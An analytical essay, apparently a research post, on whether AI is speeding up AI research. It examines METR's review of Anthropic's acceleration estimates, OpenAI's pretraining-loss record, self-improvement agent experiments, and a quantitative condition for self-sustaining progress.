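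The result was higher than some close observers had predicted. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt's formula for estimating AI progress from staff speed had given modest figures in the spring.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR based the 80 percent estimate on judgement rather than a model, and calls it substantially uncertain.

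Part of the reasoning is public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That rules out the most obvious alternative, since larger training runs would raise scores without any help from AI researchers. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025 than in its continuation. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of it. The 80 percent therefore refers mainly to AI that helps people.

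Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasoning, which explained why it credited AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a year after the same shift at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the best scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no similar doubling until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much.

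Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. It found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

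The rival account would also explain why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, the earlier trend for the whole industry would be steeper than Anthropic's, and that alone would make the later change look smaller.

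METR partly concedes the point by allowing that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over what keeps the pace high now. OpenAI's experience shows that faster progress can last well over a year without much help from AI, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted is weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have much better evidence, such as measurements of individual stages of training, but readers can't assess it. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is reasonable, but the evidence that AI was the main cause is much weaker.

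### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks.

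Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This bears on the dispute over experimental compute, because a laboratory where AI had multiplied labour but experiments had become the limit should show signs of a bottleneck. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR found that compute was plentiful, that researchers had learned to use less of it, or only that the limit was more than a year away. The finding is also compatible with an r below 1, since returns can diminish steadily without anything running out.

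Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic estimated in its public August report that AI had less than doubled its research speed. The central estimate in the private version was also just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible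 that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had a reason to avoid announcing that it had reached 2, so a private estimate close to that figure is more persuasive than a claim that served its interests would be, although it still comes from the same company and much of the same data.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should share figures for how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning, and gives OpenAI's own. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the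 negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. At a loss of 0.76, that probability is 47 percent.

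In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the 13 models in the record, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on it.

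Standard scaling laws suggest the reverse. Each tenfold increase in model size or data reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency should flatten the curve.

A sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the growth of algorithmic efficiency, though. One reason is that almost all the progress in the slow baseline period came at its very beginning. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also observes from the chart that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. If the company then put more effort and compute back into pretraining,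 loss could have dropped quickly even if ideas had not become any easier to find.

Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training compute. OpenAI has not supplied one, and without it nobody can separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but the public figures are not enough to rule it out at OpenAI.

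Another difficulty is that the test text is all code. If a laboratory trains on more code, or on code more like its own, its models will predict that text better without improving equally at everything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a typical source of pretraining gains. Better data would still be an improvement, and in the small-scale experiments by Patel and Han it mattered more than better model recipes. But the measured size of the improvement would depend heavily on the choice of test.

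The measurement may also contain errors. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, every token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress in the slow period. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. An artefact would have to affect several successive models in 2026 in the same direction, which makes it less likely than a change in OpenAI's priorities.

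Even a perfect record of loss would miss much of what laboratories do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises this limitation while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company tests on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, a point Kaplan makes and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays.

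Counting discoveries would avoid relying on saturated benchmarks or private test sets. In August 2026, in a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Anyone can check these series, which is a large advantage over the evidence from inside Anthropic, but only the series on algorithms bears directly on A. Counts also rise when more people or agents are searching, so a rise in reported software flaws might mean that each flaw became cheaper to find or that companies spent far more on looking.

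### Why an acceleration does not determine r

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency really is growing twice as fast as before. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

The left side is positive when growth is speeding up. That can happen because β is small or because effort is growing fast enough to outrun a large β. An acceleration establishes only that λ·g_R exceeded β·g_A for a time, which is the same as

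r > g_A / g_R

The acceleration therefore sets a lower bound on r, which falls as effort grows faster. If efficiency tripled in the year of the acceleration, r would have to exceed 1 if effort also tripled, but only one third if effort grew 27-fold.

The effort needed to speed up progress depends on the returns to research. For example, if efficiency triples each year at first and its growth rate then doubles, it rises ninefold in the following year. With λ = 1, effort must double to double the pace, and must rise by a further factor of 9^β to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

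| r | β | Rise in effort for one year at the doubled pace | Rise in effort for each further year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 18-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 162-fold | 81-fold |

Someone who saw only the progress could not tell which row was true. The last row looks extreme for a laboratory staffed only by people, but less so for one whose workforce is partly software.

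Cotra estimates how much AI must have raised research effort at Anthropic. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than 2. The factor is 2.5 if algorithms had supplied two thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they had supplied half. Allowing for doubt about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that range.

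Cotra then adds the effect in the last column of the table. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, while the human staff keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. This brings the estimate to roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because self-reports have been far from measured speeds before. Still, it is evidence against Anthropic's April statement that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40.

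This argument infers effort from the observed progress, so it can't also serve as independent evidence on r. One could try starting from the staff's reports instead. Suppose AI made labour 12 times as productive within the year, and effort would have tripled anyway. With equal weights on labour and compute, effort rose by 3 × √12, or about 10-fold, and the doubling in the example implies an r of 1.3. If AI made labour only 3 times as productive, effort rose about 5-fold and r is 2.3. A smaller contribution from AI thus implies higher returns, provided that research effort caused the acceleration.

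The equation treats θ, the general pace of research, as constant. Under the rival explanation, large-scale reinforcement learning opened up a new supply of easy improvements at Anthropic in late 2025. If that happened, θ rose for a while, progress sped up without a surge in effort or a high r, and the floor of g_A/g_R doesn't hold.

Separating these possibilities requires g_R, which laboratories do not publish. The closest available figure is from OpenAI, which reported that internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) rose 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. How much this added to research effort depends on the weight given to coding inference. With everything else unchanged, a weight of one tenth means that effort rose 1.6-fold in six months, or 2.5-fold a year. A weight of one third means that it rose 4.6-fold, or about 21-fold a year.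 In the example above, a weight of one tenth would imply an r of nearly 10, and a weight of one third an r of about 0.9.

The low weight is more realistic for the start of the period, when the share was tiny. Better models may also have done more with each unit of compute. In addition, the statement is about OpenAI, while the best measurement of acceleration is from Anthropic. Estimating r requires data on headcount, compute and algorithmic progress together. METR saw all three at one company, but Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things.

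Observing progress for longer could provide some of the missing information, because a temporary surge should fade within months once AI's contribution to research stops growing. But each new model raises research effort again before the effect of the last one has faded.

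## What a short agent run can show about long-run returns

Laboratories change their models, staff and computers at once, and they don't publish the figures needed to separate the effects. In a self-improvement run, the experimenters know what they spent, hold the model fixed and record every attempt. Even so, we can't calculate r from the best candidate, the AIDE² run, in which an agent spent eight days rewriting the harness of a research agent. A better experiment could fix most of the problems.

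### A grade is not an efficiency

The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of research effort. The run tested 100 agents, the original and 99 rewrites, with the same budget per task. Counting only effort within this run, cumulative effort doubled 6.6 times between the first agent and the hundredth. The only measure of output is the hidden grade, g, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The table shows three ways of converting this grade into an efficiency, assuming a maximum grade of 1.

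| Quantity treated as efficiency | Start | End | Doublings | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, g | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Inverse of the shortfall, 1/(1 − g) | 3.37 | 4.50 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Odds, g/(1 − g) | 2.37 | 3.50 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The results differ fourfold, and none is an estimate of r. A grade capped at 1 cannot double from 0.703, so the first row would show a tiny return even if the new agent did the same research at a thousandth of the cost.

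Efficiency has to be measured by how much work an agent needs to reach a fixed score. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) builds a general theory of capability on such comparisons. It defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance the system can reach at each budget of work, given the same outside information. The better system at any level of performance is the one that gets there with less work. AIDE² fixed the budget and compared the scores. Converting a difference in scores into a difference in work requires knowing how quickly the old agent's score rises as its budget grows.

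The published results contain part of such a curve. On the optimisation contests of ALE-Bench, the final agent, AIDE₈₅, scored 1790 with $5 per task and 1858 with $20 and a longer time limit, a gain of 34 points per doubling of the budget. The starting agent, AIDE₀, scored 1536 with $5. If its score rose at the same rate, it would need another 7.5 doublings, or about $900 per task, to match AIDE₈₅'s score with $5. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 180-fold, but the estimate falls to 45-fold or rises to 2,900-fold if the slope changes by one standard error. AIDE₀ might also never reach that score, because its prompts outgrow the model's context window. The efficiency gain may therefore have been very large even though the grade rose by only a tenth. Running AIDE₀ at several budgets would settle how large it was.

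Effort is also hard to measure because nobody knows how much earlier work to count, the same problem that undid the speedrun estimate. Suppose that efficiency rose tenfold over 99 new rewrites. If the work already in AIDE₀ was worth 10 rewrites, the new ones multiplied total effort by 10.9, and r is about 0.96. If it was worth 100 rewrites, total effort roughly doubled, and r is about 3.3.

### How many improvements chance would produce

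Srikanth and colleagues describe the seven accepted rewrites as a sustained trend, since each beat every agent before it. But a series in which nothing improves also sets records. Suppose that the 100 grades were independent draws from one fixed distribution. The second draw has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of being the best of three, and the k-th has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of new records after the first draw is

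1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

*Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) derives this result and the variance, which is the sum of 1/k − 1/k². For 100 draws, the standard deviation is about 1.9, and the paper's exact formula gives an 11 percent chance of seven or more new records. The three complete AIDE² runs accepted 7, 4 and 2 rewrites, a total of 13. If each run tried 100 agents, chance alone would produce an average total of 12.6.

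The count is therefore no evidence of compounding, in which earlier improvements make later ones easier to find or larger. The spacing of the records is also no evidence of diminishing returns. Accepted rewrites became rarer as the main run went on, but independent draws produce the same pattern because each record is harder to beat than the last. On average, independent draws produce 3.5 new records in the first half of the series and 0.7 in the second, compared with five and two in the main run.

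The independence model does not fit the experiment exactly. Proposals that crashed received no grade, so there were fewer than 100 draws. This matters little, because even if half the proposals had crashed, the expected number of accepted rewrites would still be 3.5. More seriously, each proposal edits the incumbent, the best agent so far, so the distribution of scores shifts whenever the system accepts a rewrite. The 1/k rule requires independent draws, and Godrèche and colleagues devote most of their review to correlated series that break it. If each rewrite had been as likely to beat the incumbent as to fall short of it, the system would have accepted about fifty. It accepted seven, so the typical rewrite either crashed or made the score worse.

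The size of the rise is more informative than the number of steps. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If grading noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, luck would account for a rise of about 0.025, a third of the actual rise. For luck to explain the whole rise, the standard deviation would have to be 0.03. That seems too high, given that Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs.

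But real differences between rewrites could quite plausibly have a spread of 0.03. The rejected proposals that Srikanth and colleagues list have grades from 0.654 to 0.750. So the rise could be real without compounding if AIDE-human, the production agent that wrote the proposals, produced 99 variants of roughly the starting quality and the system kept the best.

The held-out benchmarks played no part in selection, so their results rule out noise as the explanation. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ by 254 points, more than seven standard errors. This is much better evidence of improvement than the number of accepted rewrites, but it doesn't show whether the gains came from compounding or from picking the best of many variants. A fairly simple control would have AIDE-human write all 99 rewrites starting from AIDE₀, then compare the best of them with the last agent in the chain.

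The held-out scores also weakly suggest that progress slowed. On ALE-Bench, the lineage gained 3.8 points per step up to step 47 and 2.0 points per step from there to step 85. The difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the slowdown may not be real, but nothing suggests that progress was speeding up.

### When the improved agent becomes the improver

Even if its edits compounded, the main run would not be recursive, because AIDE-human wrote every proposal. By Sunehag's criterion, improvement is recursive only if a system helps to build a successor that is better at improving: the successor must need less work for the next gain of similar size, or get a bigger gain from the same resources. This must continue across generations under the same evaluator. The only test of this in the AIDE² work, the ignition test, covered one generation and was inconclusive.

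*Hyperagents* offers a usable measure of an agent's skill at improving other agents, called imp@50. The agent gets 50 attempts to produce better versions of a given starting agent, and its score is the gain of the best one on held-out tasks. The improver stays fixed throughout, so the score excludes any progress it makes on itself. The paper also compares whole runs in which the improver can rewrite itself with runs in which it can't, repeating each five times. When the improver could change, the median scores were 0.710 for predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and 0.372 for designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. When the original improver did all the rewriting, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213.

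These gaps are far larger than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, the starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and in the median run the fixed improver failed to repair this in 100 rounds. The large difference therefore partly reflects whether an improver fixed this basic fault. *Hyperagents* cautions that results from fixed models and finite benchmarks do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

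A run that did close the loop could give a value for r. Each new agent would write its own successor, and the experimenters would record the cost of every doubling in research efficiency. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, each doubling costs 2^(β−1) times as much as the one before. If q is that ratio, then

r = 1/(1 + log₂ q)

If the first doubling cost $20,000 and the second $14,000, q would be 0.7 and r about 2.1. If the second doubling instead cost $28,000, r would be about 0.67. The calculation needs an improver that changes, a measure of efficiency instead of a grade, and at least two doublings. AIDE² met none of these conditions in its main run. Even a run that met them all would give r only for one kind of software on one set of tasks.

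### From an eight-day run to a laboratory

Extending such a value to a laboratory raises further problems, beginning with time. AIDE² took about two hours to write and test each proposal. A laboratory that needs six months to train a model would take almost fifty years to go through 99 rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay before a gain in capability raises research productivity as a separate variable from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of improvement. The separation is useful because the delay strongly affects how fast gains accumulate. If every round adds 10 percent, efficiency triples in a day of two-hour rounds but rises by only 21 percent in a year of six-month ones. A short run can examine whether gains grow or shrink from round to round over a small range, but it can't follow the process through the many doublings needed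 to measure β well.

Measuring progress by calendar time can also mislead in the other direction. Sunehag points out that progress may speed up even as each improvement takes more work than the last, if the work done per month rises even faster. More agents, more machines and better sharing of results can all have this effect. A laboratory's progress could therefore accelerate for years without meeting the criterion for recursive improvement.

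The second mismatch is that experimenters keep the model fixed, whereas laboratories replace it every few months. With fixed weights, a better harness can only draw out abilities the model already has, so gains must eventually run out. This would make r look lower than it is for a laboratory that also improves the model. A new model may need a different harness, which would allow a new set of easy improvements. Old improvements may also stop helping, as when the improved AIDE² harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5 on MLE-Bench. A flattening curve with one model is therefore weak evidence about returns over several generations of models.

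Checking a result also takes far less time and computing in these runs than in much of AI research. A program can score an optimisation contest or a small training job within hours, but the benefits of a new architecture may appear only in a very large training run. People also have to supply the tests for these runs. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design cheap tests that would rank AI models in the same order as expensive benchmarks. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own work and $100 for trial runs. The best test ordered about 75 percent of pairs of models correctly. The highest possible score was 91 percent, because the expensive benchmarks disagree with one another.

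An accuracy of 75 percent is low for a self-improvement loop, which has to find a few good changes among many bad ones. Suppose that 7 of every 100 rewrites are real improvements and that a test judges each rewrite correctly 75 percent of the time. It accepts about 5 of the good ones and 23 of the 93 bad ones, so four in five accepted changes make the agent worse. At 91 percent accuracy, more than half of the accepted changes still make it worse. Successive versions of an agent are probably harder to rank than the models in this experiment because they probably differ less. Better tests or repeated runs would help, but every round would take more resources.

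The last mismatch is that an agent run improves harness code, while algorithmic efficiency (A) concerns the compute needed to train a model, which a better harness doesn't change. A better harness can make an automated researcher more productive per dollar, which raises research effort (R). A run is therefore more informative about the link between capability and effort than about the return to that effort. It also can't detect innovations that help only in large training runs.

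*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) suggests that changing the harness may have a limited effect. The study tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours, and later tested some of them in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave steadier results in their makers' own harnesses than in the shared one, but their best result in three attempts hardly changed. If harnesses mainly make a model more reliable, a better one can raise the model's average score only as far as its best score. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the seven, had an average score of 0.739 and an average best-of-three score of 0.790. Three attempts don't establish the best a model can do, and AIDE₈₅ shows that larger gains are possible when the starting harness is crude. Still, a harness that people have already refined may have much less room for improvement than a training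 method.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Suppose, though, that a harness or some other part of AI research really did begin to improve itself faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues explain why the whole might accelerate only for a while. They imagine a process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If AI helps only with the second, its cost can fall toward zero, but the cost of the first remains.

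Suppose the first part uses 10 units of compute and the second uses 90. Only A₂ improves. Its first doubling takes 10 days, and each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, as it would at r = 2 with λ = 1.

| Doubling of A₂ | Days it takes | Total cost afterwards | Overall gain in A | Growth rate of A per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 55.0 | 1.8-fold | 6.0% |
| Second | 7.1 | 32.5 | 3.1-fold | 7.4% |
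| Third | 5.0 | 21.3 | 4.7-fold | 8.5% |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 15.6 | 6.4-fold | 8.7% |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 12.8 | 7.8-fold | 7.9% |
| Sixth | 1.8 | 11.4 | 8.8-fold | 6.6% |
| Seventh | 1.3 | 10.7 | 9.3-fold | 5.1% |

For almost four weeks, overall efficiency grows faster and faster. Its growth then slows, even though the second part is improving faster than ever, and overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold. An experimenter who stopped after the third doubling would have seen a real acceleration and no sign that it would end. The example is optimistic because it lets the second part keep accelerating after overall growth has slowed. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the AI that improves the second part depends on overall efficiency, so a stall there also weakens the research.

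An experiment confined to one part also has the opposite limitation. It would measure an r of 2 for A₂ but leave out the fixed cost of the first part. AIDE² and the coding-agent runs all work on one part, the harness.

Some components also have little room to improve. A kernel, the low-level code that performs a calculation on a processor, may already use 50 percent of the processor's capacity. Its efficiency can then only double, however good the researcher. If kernels accounted for half of a process's running time, perfecting them would raise overall efficiency by a third. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, so a limit on one component is poor evidence that all components are similarly limited. The apple-picking model predicts a similar flattening, but because the agents have limited reach.

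Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less where checking takes many, as with new architectures. These are the conditions for a spurt. Another spurt can follow if AI becomes useful for the part of research that was holding back progress, so a long acceleration could consist of several short ones. To distinguish a spurt from a more lasting acceleration, a laboratory would have to report which parts of its research AI is speeding up and what share of total cost the other parts represent.

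### Advantages over the historical record

Short agent runs avoid some faults of historical estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, argues that statistical work on existing data has already yielded much of what it can. It also objects to the Jones model, which economists developed for an economy where research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Forecasters now apply the model to inputs that might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress. A longer historical record would not fix this, because research inputs have never grown that fast in any field.

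Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers random compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. They accept that experiments won't settle the question, partly because testing an idea at frontier scale requires frontier-scale compute. Their proposals are for research in general, but the argument also applies to self-improvement runs, because experimenters can run the same search with two different improvers and hold everything else constant, while they can't repeat the past decade of language modelling with half the compute.

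Researchers can also repeat an agent run to see how much luck affects the result. Li and colleagues made 756 runs, three for every combination of model and task. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score but by 0.122 when each was judged by its best attempts. With a single run of each, the researchers could easily have misjudged the gap. Each field has only one history, so researchers have to use a model to guess the statistical error. With cheaper models or simpler tasks, they could afford to repeat runs like AIDE² more often.

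The greatest advantage of short runs is that they can test AI labour directly. Every historical estimate of r describes human researchers, but a takeoff depends on what AI researchers can do. The two may differ especially in λ, the exponent that accounts for losses from working in parallel, because copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas.

Sunehag cites an analysis by Toby Ord that can be used to roughly estimate λ. Using OpenAI's published results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark, Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about four times as many as one. Each of the four agents therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so if they worked in parallel at the same speed, they finished in about half the time. Four times the labour doubled the pace, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is about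 0.5. Under the same assumption, sixteen agents finished in about a quarter of the time, which also gives a λ of about 0.5.

If a field's β stays the same when agents replace people, r changes in proportion to λ. For example, if human research has a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, its r is 1.4. Agents with a λ of 0.5 would have an r of 1.0, exactly at the threshold. The estimate of λ comes from one benchmark and one way of organising the agents, and better coordination might raise it. But an experimenter could repeat the measurement on research tasks within days, varying the number of agents and their instructions. The historical data for language models can hardly separate λ from β.

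## Combining the evidence in a forecast of takeoff

Knowing r would not be enough to predict whether AI progress will feed on itself. The return to research is what a given amount of effort achieves, and a forecast also needs to know how much effort better AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which capability grows faster and faster although human labour and compute stay fixed:

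r × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose better algorithms raise efficiency by 1 percent. This makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and the added effort raises efficiency again, with r measuring this last response. Progress accelerates if this further gain in efficiency is more than 1 percent. The simpler threshold of r > 1 applies only when a 1 percent rise in efficiency leads to a 1 percent rise in effort.

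| Factor | Evidence that informs it | Value used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | Historical growth of efficiency and effort | 1 | Both growth rates are uncertain |
| Response of effort to capability | Uplift studies, speed-ups at laboratories, self-improvement runs | Unknown | Few studies measure total effort |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Benchmark scores of models trained with different amounts of compute | 6.5 | Treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable |

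Self-improvement runs belong in the second row because they improve the harness and not the training method.

The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, a doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, which is 6.5 × ln 2, and Cunningham and colleagues assume the same rise for a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the product of the factors. If Epoch AI had made its points half as large, the third factor would double and the second would halve.

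### The calibration

If r is 1, the condition becomes 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, where ε is the proportional gain in research effort per ECI point. Each point must therefore add more than about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

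To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff poll suggests, each point added about 9 percent (ln 4 / 16). That is well short of 15 percent, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining.

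The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, as in Epoch AI's best guess, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The fourfold uplift then exceeds the threshold, but a twofold uplift, at about 4 percent per point, does not. The table gives the product of the three factors in each case.

| Gain over 16 ECI points | Effort added per point | Product if r = 1 | Product if r = 2.1 |
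|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort doubles | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Total effort quadruples | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Staff work 4 times as fast, labour weight 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Staff work 4 times as fast, labour weight one third | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The last two rows are more realistic than the second because the poll asked staff about their own output, not about total effort, which includes experimental compute. On that basis, even a true fourfold uplift in staff output falls short of the threshold at both values of r.

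But these figures are all averages over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If total effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the current value would be 17 percent, above the threshold even at r = 1. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that progress was not self-sustaining over the whole period since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the present and weaker still about next year.

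Company accounts could also be used to estimate ε. Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers. Rough figures from 2023 suggest that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to running about 16 to 35 percent more copies. Under the paper's assumptions, ε equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.3, the share would have to exceed 51 percent to cross the threshold if r is 1, or 24 percent if r is 2.1. With a multiplier of 0.15, no share would be enough if r is 1, and 49 percent would be needed if r is 2.1. No laboratory publishes this share. An outsider who knew it could track progress toward the threshold without relying on self-reported productivity.

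Progress could also accelerate with the product below 1 if AI companies used rising revenue to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop separately and expect it to be slower. Even if the product is above 1, the acceleration might be confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, while abilities with wider economic value improve more slowly.

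### A rule for updating

Evidence should move a forecast only to the extent that it is likelier under one value of r than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a forecaster choosing between r = 2 and r = 0.5,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if r = 2) / P(evidence if r = 0.5)

A result that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true doesn't change the odds of that hypothesis, however impressive the result is. The probabilities below are illustrative, and other people may prefer different ones.

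For language models, historical estimates of r mostly fall between 1 and 2.1. Suppose that such estimates typically miss by a factor of two in either direction. The chance of getting an estimate in that range is then 37 percent if the true r is 2 and 14 percent if it is 0.5, so such an estimate multiplies the odds that r is 2 rather than 0.5 by 2.6.

In both cases, scores in a self-improvement run are likely to rise and then level off, because the model stays fixed and the agent runs out of obvious faults to fix. Probabilities of 80 and 90 percent seem fair for this result, and they lower the odds only slightly. A report of fourfold uplift is about as likely at either value of r, since it concerns how much effort AI adds. It therefore affects the estimate of the second factor rather than the odds on r.

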